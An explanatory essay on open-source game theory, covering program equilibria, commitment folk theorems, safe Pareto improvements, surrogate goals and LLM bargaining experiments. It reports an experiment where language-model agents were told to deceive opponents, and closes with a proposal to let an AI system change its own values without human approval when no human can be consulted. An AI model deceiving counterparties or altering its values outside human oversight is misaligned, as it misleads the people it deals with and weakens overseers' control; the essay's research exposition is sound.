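Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds that each have 10,000 dollars left to spend. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units, and cares nothing for the other town. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both spend on global warming, each gets 40,000, but either could then get 50,000 by switching to its own streets. They can each get 40,000 if each makes its climate donation conditional on the other's.

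Conditional commitments can also go wrong when both sides make them. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010), which aims to avoid this problem, gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor by 50. No pair of prices fits both promises. If Ann and Ben each promise to match what the other does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their promises, which don't determine which outcome occurs.

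### Programs that read each other

Computer programs avoid this ambiguity as long as they finish running, because each one turns its input into a definite act. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses an act. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. In the simplest cooperative example, which others had described in the 1980s, each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise.

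| Ann's payoff, Ben's payoff | Ben: always cooperate | Ben: always defect | Ben: cooperate only with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Ann: always defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Ann: cooperate only with a copy | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit the copy-checking program, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

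This kind of cooperation is fragile because the two programs have to match character for character. Renaming one variable in one of them prevents cooperation, even though the program behaves exactly as before. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the two charities' programs would probably differ, since each might contain code for its own charity's causes.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a sturdier program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a fixed length and cooperates only if one of them shows that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it, provided that its proof system proves only true statements.

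One might expect two DupocBots to defect against each other, since each seems to need a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on without end. In fact they cooperate if the permitted length is great enough. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can establish that much by examining the code, so it can also prove that they cooperate. Both programs then find this proof and act on it. (The complete argument uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.)

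Programs can also simulate each other, but if each always ran the other before acting, neither would ever finish. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem by cooperating outright 1% of the time and otherwise running the opponent's program and copying the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain always cooperates, and every program before it copies that result.

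Reading arbitrary code is much harder than reading code designed for the purpose. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. Partial information can still help. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other, both in equilibrium and under replicator dynamics.

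### How much conditional commitments can achieve

Kalai and colleagues proved that conditional commitments can, in principle, achieve almost anything the players could agree to. Their commitment folk theorem shows that every finite two-player game has a set of conditional commitments whose equilibria can produce any feasible pair of payoffs, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other could force on her. Feasible payoffs include averages that the players can reach through a joint lottery. The commitments are voluntary, since each player may also play the original game without one. A similar theorem holds for repeated games, but here the players need to meet only once.

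In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can hold the other down to 1 by defecting. The equilibria therefore include 3 for each, along with some very unequal results. Suppose Ann and Ben commit to a lottery in which both cooperate with probability 1/3, and Ben alone cooperates with probability 2/3. Ann gets

1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 4 ≈ 3.67,

and Ben gets 1. He cannot gain by withdrawing, because she would then defect and leave him with at most 1. They don't need a third party to run the lottery. Each can secretly choose a number and let the sum decide, so that neither can bias the result.

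The theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. When they have private information, conditional commitments can still support many agreements, but *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) includes only those that are incentive compatible, meaning that no player could gain by misreporting what she knows. This condition can exclude good agreements. For example, a country with a weak army has a reason to claim that it is strong, so its rival may prefer fighting to believing it.

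*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds a device that lets players reveal private information only if certain conditions are met. For example, a country could let its rival inspect its army if the rival had committed not to exploit any weakness it found. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this setting. It gives sufficient conditions for players to reach, without a mediator, an agreement such that no other would be better for everyone, even once all the private information is known.

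With so many stable outcomes, the players may insist on different ones. Ann could submit a program that accepts only the lottery worth 3.67 to her, and Ben could submit one that accepts only its mirror image. Both programs would then defect, leaving each player with 1.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which sensible choices lead to conflict. Ann and Ben let AI assistants arrange a meeting. Ann gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and Ben's preferences are the reverse. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0. Ann thinks Ben's program will probably demand slot 2 but give way to a program that always insists on slot 1, so her best choice is to submit such a program. Ben makes the corresponding guess about Ann's program and submits one that always insists on slot 2, so they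 never meet. The programs could read each other perfectly, but Ann and Ben had already chosen them based on wrong guesses about which program they would face.

### A simulated war in place of a real one

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. An SPI makes failed bargaining less harmful without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair.

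DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Each does so before it can check what the other has done. A promise to withdraw incompatible demands may not help, because it gives the other side an incentive to demand more.

Suppose the resource is worth 100. If the demands clash, the two sides fight a war. Each has an even chance of winning and loses 80 from the fighting, so the war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 80 = −30 to each. Before making their demands, they could instead agree to settle any clash by simulating the war and giving the resource to the simulated winner.

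| Demands | Payoffs with a real war | Payoffs with a simulated war |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | −30, −30 | 50, 50 |
| 60 and 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 40 and 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |

Both sides still demand 60, but neither loses 80 by fighting. The same arrangement works if one side is stronger. If that side had a 70% chance of winning, the simulated war would give the two sides 70 and 30 on average, instead of the −10 and −50 they would get from a real war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent.

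In general, let p be the strategies that the agents start with, f(p) the strategies after the change, and Uᵢ the payoff to agent i. The change f is an SPI if

Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for every agent i and every p under consideration, and at least one agent gains in at least one case.

The comparison holds each side's original demand fixed, but making war cheaper may tempt a side to demand more. Suppose each side can demand 60 or 40, and they split the resource equally if both demand 40. Let r be the chance that the other side demands 60. When war is real, demanding 60 is better if

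60(1 − r) − 30r > 50(1 − r) + 40r,

that is, if r is below 1/8. When the war is simulated, demanding 60 is better by 10 whatever the other side does. A cautious side that would have settled for 40 therefore now demands 60. Its opponent, who would have received 60, gets only 50 from the simulated war and would have done better to refuse the arrangement.

To prevent this, each side has to bargain as if the war were still real. DiGiovanni defines this condition in two ways. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not joined the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it breaks the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side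 would not join. Researchers don't yet agree whether the stricter condition is necessary.

### Why an agent might decline, and what it can count on

An SPI makes everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but each agent still has to decide whether to take part. DiGiovanni lists three reasons to decline:

- Others who take part may bargain more aggressively because conflict now costs them less.
- Others who stay out may bargain more aggressively against anyone who takes part.
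- The agents may insist on different SPIs, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues identify conditions under which none of these reasons applies. Their approach uses renegotiation programs, each of which contains a default program that sets its demands. A renegotiation program works out what would happen if the two defaults met. If the result would be wasteful and the other program also renegotiates, each proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they adopt it if their proposals match. Otherwise, the program follows its default. For instance, if one program demanded 50% of a resource and the other demanded 80% and threatened to use a doomsday device, they could agree to fight without the device.

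Requiring the proposals to match does not solve the third problem. In a more elaborate version, each program names a set of acceptable results, which can depend on the other program's set, and the two adopt a Pareto-optimal result from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, given certain beliefs, each player is at least as well off using a program that guarantees both players at least the lowest payoff they could each get in any Pareto-optimal outcome.

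In the war example, the efficient outcomes are the peaceful divisions of the 100. The worst of these for Ann gives Ben everything and her 0. If war would otherwise break out, she can add to her set every result that gives Ben exactly 0 and gives her 0 or more. Ben can do the reverse. Their sets then overlap where both get 0, which could happen, for example, if they leave the resource unused. Ann's offer gives Ben no new reason to hold out, since he could have got 0 by conceding everything.

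The guarantee raises each side's payoff from −30 to 0, still well below the 50 they would get from a simulated war. If a real war reduced each side's payoff by only 40, each would get 10 from fighting, and the guarantee would add nothing. It is mainly useful against outcomes worse than total surrender. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plain-language account of the result, gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the guarantee prevents annihilation.

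No stronger guarantee is possible on the same assumptions, because Ann may be almost certain that Ben will accept her favourite fallback, and so offer him nothing better than the minimum. Ben may be just as confident about her and do the same.

The result assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, commit independently, and can verify each other's programs, including what a program would have done against a different opponent. Each player must also be certain that others won't punish her for being willing to renegotiate. The argument for this last assumption is that Ben gains nothing by bargaining harder against Ann if doing so loses him the fallback she offers.

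DiGiovanni now doubts parts of this argument. Ben may avoid studying Ann's program closely and bargain harder against everyone who uses SPIs, because he fears that she will exploit what he learns. The published algorithm also offers its fallback too freely, which invites exploitation, although making the offer conditional seems to solve this. According to DiGiovanni, unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't require the players to commit at the same time, but this needs further checking.

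### Promises that others can check afterwards

Countries and companies can rarely read each other's decision procedures. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that an observer can check by watching what the players do. Courts or the fear of losing a good reputation can enforce such promises.

In their main example, two countries dispute a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the whole passage or just the disputed part, and can back its claim with an announcement or its navy. A country that alone claims the whole passage suffers from international outrage. By default, therefore, both claim only the disputed part and play a version of Chicken:

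| Payoffs to the two countries | Second announces | Second sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| First announces | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| First sends its navy | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If each country expects to get nearly 5, they can't agree on any single outcome, because no outcome gives the two countries more than 7 in total. The total reaches 7 when both claim the whole passage and only one sends its navy, in which case that country gets 8 and the other gets −1.

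Instead of acting directly, the countries can play a "token game". Each writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. They have promised in advance to carry out a particular lottery for each combination. If only the first country writes "navy", for example, it gets the payoff of 8 with probability 2/3 and the payoff of −1 with probability 1/3. On average it gets 5 and the other country gets 2. The lotteries turn every original payoff v into 0.6v + 2:

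| Average payoffs in the token game | Second writes "announce" | Second writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| First writes "announce" | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| First writes "navy" | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

(Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last cell, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can produce with an even chance of 2 and −10.) Because rescaling the payoffs this way doesn't change the strategic problem, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that each country will write down what it would otherwise have done. If so, neither country does worse in any outcome, and both lose less in a clash.

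A token game cannot help Ann and Ben in the version of Chicken where they get −0.5 each if both yield. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this kind of rescaling fails in any two-player game where two or more of the default payoff pairs are already Pareto-optimal. Here, every outcome in which at least one driver yields is Pareto-optimal, so the rescaling would have to leave those payoffs unchanged. The only formula of this form that does so also leaves the crash at −10.

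If Ann and Ben could credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they could promise to toss a coin for who yields whenever both would have dared. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that, with such disclosure, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) exists whenever some outcome that could occur by default is inefficient. But an observer can't easily check what someone would have done, and Ann has a reason to claim she would have dared if nothing worse than a coin toss can follow.

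Players can also promise not to use certain options, as in disarmament. Such a promise is easy to check, but the right one may be hard to find. Deciding whether a game has any safe Pareto improvement (SPI) of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose a rival demands that a business owner leave the local market, and threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking the business. The owner can have an AI agent negotiate for her, and make it as averse to the rival burning 100 dollars as to the rival spending the money on the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out this threat costs the rival the same, and the threat is just as likely to make the agent give in. But if the agent refuses and the rival burns the money,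 the owner loses nothing.

Consider again the target who faces a demand for 100 and a harm of 1,000, and suppose she gives in half the time. Each threat costs her

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 550

on average. If all threats move to a harmless surrogate, she loses only 50. The threatener gains and loses exactly as much as before. A policy of refusing every threat could spare her the 50 too, but only if enough threateners respond to it.

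The surrogate goal has to be credible. If the rival suspects that the agent doesn't mind burned money, threatening the business is still the better choice. Even a rival who believes in the surrogate goal is indifferent between the two threats, so the agent may have to give in slightly more readily to threats to burn money, or slightly less readily to threats against the business. DiGiovanni suggests that an extra inducement could also compensate threateners for the risk that the goal is not genuine.

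Timing may also matter. An agent that adopts the surrogate goal before setting its bargaining policy still stands to lose something if it refuses a threat. If the owner instead sets the policy knowing that burned money can't hurt her, she has a reason to make it tougher, and the rival has less reason to accept the surrogate.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can follow such a goal. They chose burning money as the surrogate threat and tried four methods:

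- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate context, so the model did not know at the last step that the original threat was harmless.
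- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

GPT-4 helped write 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected. Each contained an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same, and a pointless threat, such as spending 100 dollars on baking pineapple pizzas. The models answered each version 20 times so that the researchers could estimate how often the models gave in. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions before they could test the methods.

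Fine-tuning came closest to making the models treat both kinds of threat alike, followed closely by the three-step procedure. The simple prompt did much worse. In the three-step procedure, GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios to test whether the models would start protecting money from fire when nobody was making a threat. They measured how much each method changed the models' choices.

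| Method | Approximate change in choices where there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | At most 1% to 5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10% |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on scores in tests of general ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of them, mostly because the model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it is nearly as accurate as fine-tuning and has the fewest side effects.

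The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may well follow a simple prompt better. The tests show that a model can respond to a surrogate threat as it would to an ordinary one, but they leave out the threatener, so they don't show that a rival would believe this and switch threats. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real target might run its own advertisements in reply, and nobody has worked out the equivalent response to burned money.

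### Language models that write and read strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, examined whether language models can take part in program games. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not relying on the names. Models made more mistakes with strategies that involve chance.

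In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Some agents were told to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. In each of ten cycles, the programs played ten rounds, and then each agent saw its opponent's code and the results and rewrote its own program. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can collect their own coins or take the other player's at that player's expense.

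Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used replicator dynamics to see which type of agent would spread. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of honest cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable.

This is weak evidence about conditional commitments because each game had ten rounds, so a program could reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code. The agents increasingly wrote programs that did this. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and came to resemble Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

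In Glass's dictator game, one player either shares a sum equally or keeps it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, makes that decision based only on both players' strategies, which are written in ordinary English. Of the nine strategies Glass tested, the most successful was to share with exactly those who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. When two copies of the winning strategy met, sharing and taking were equally consistent with their instructions, as they are when two players promise to match each other. The model chose sharing. However, the ranking depends on which strategies were included, and none of them could change in response to the results.

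The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying whether models would make commitments that rule out SPIs. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) announces a brief first report on this question but gives no figures. DiGiovanni's agenda lists several failures to look for: a model might recommend an irrevocable demand without considering safer alternatives, overlook an SPI where one is clearly advisable, or reject one because of a mistake about the other side's incentives. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much we can learn about later models from current ones.

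Developers could also accidentally rule out SPIs. In DiGiovanni's example, a company forbids its AI system from changing its values without human approval, which seems a sensible precaution. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any human.
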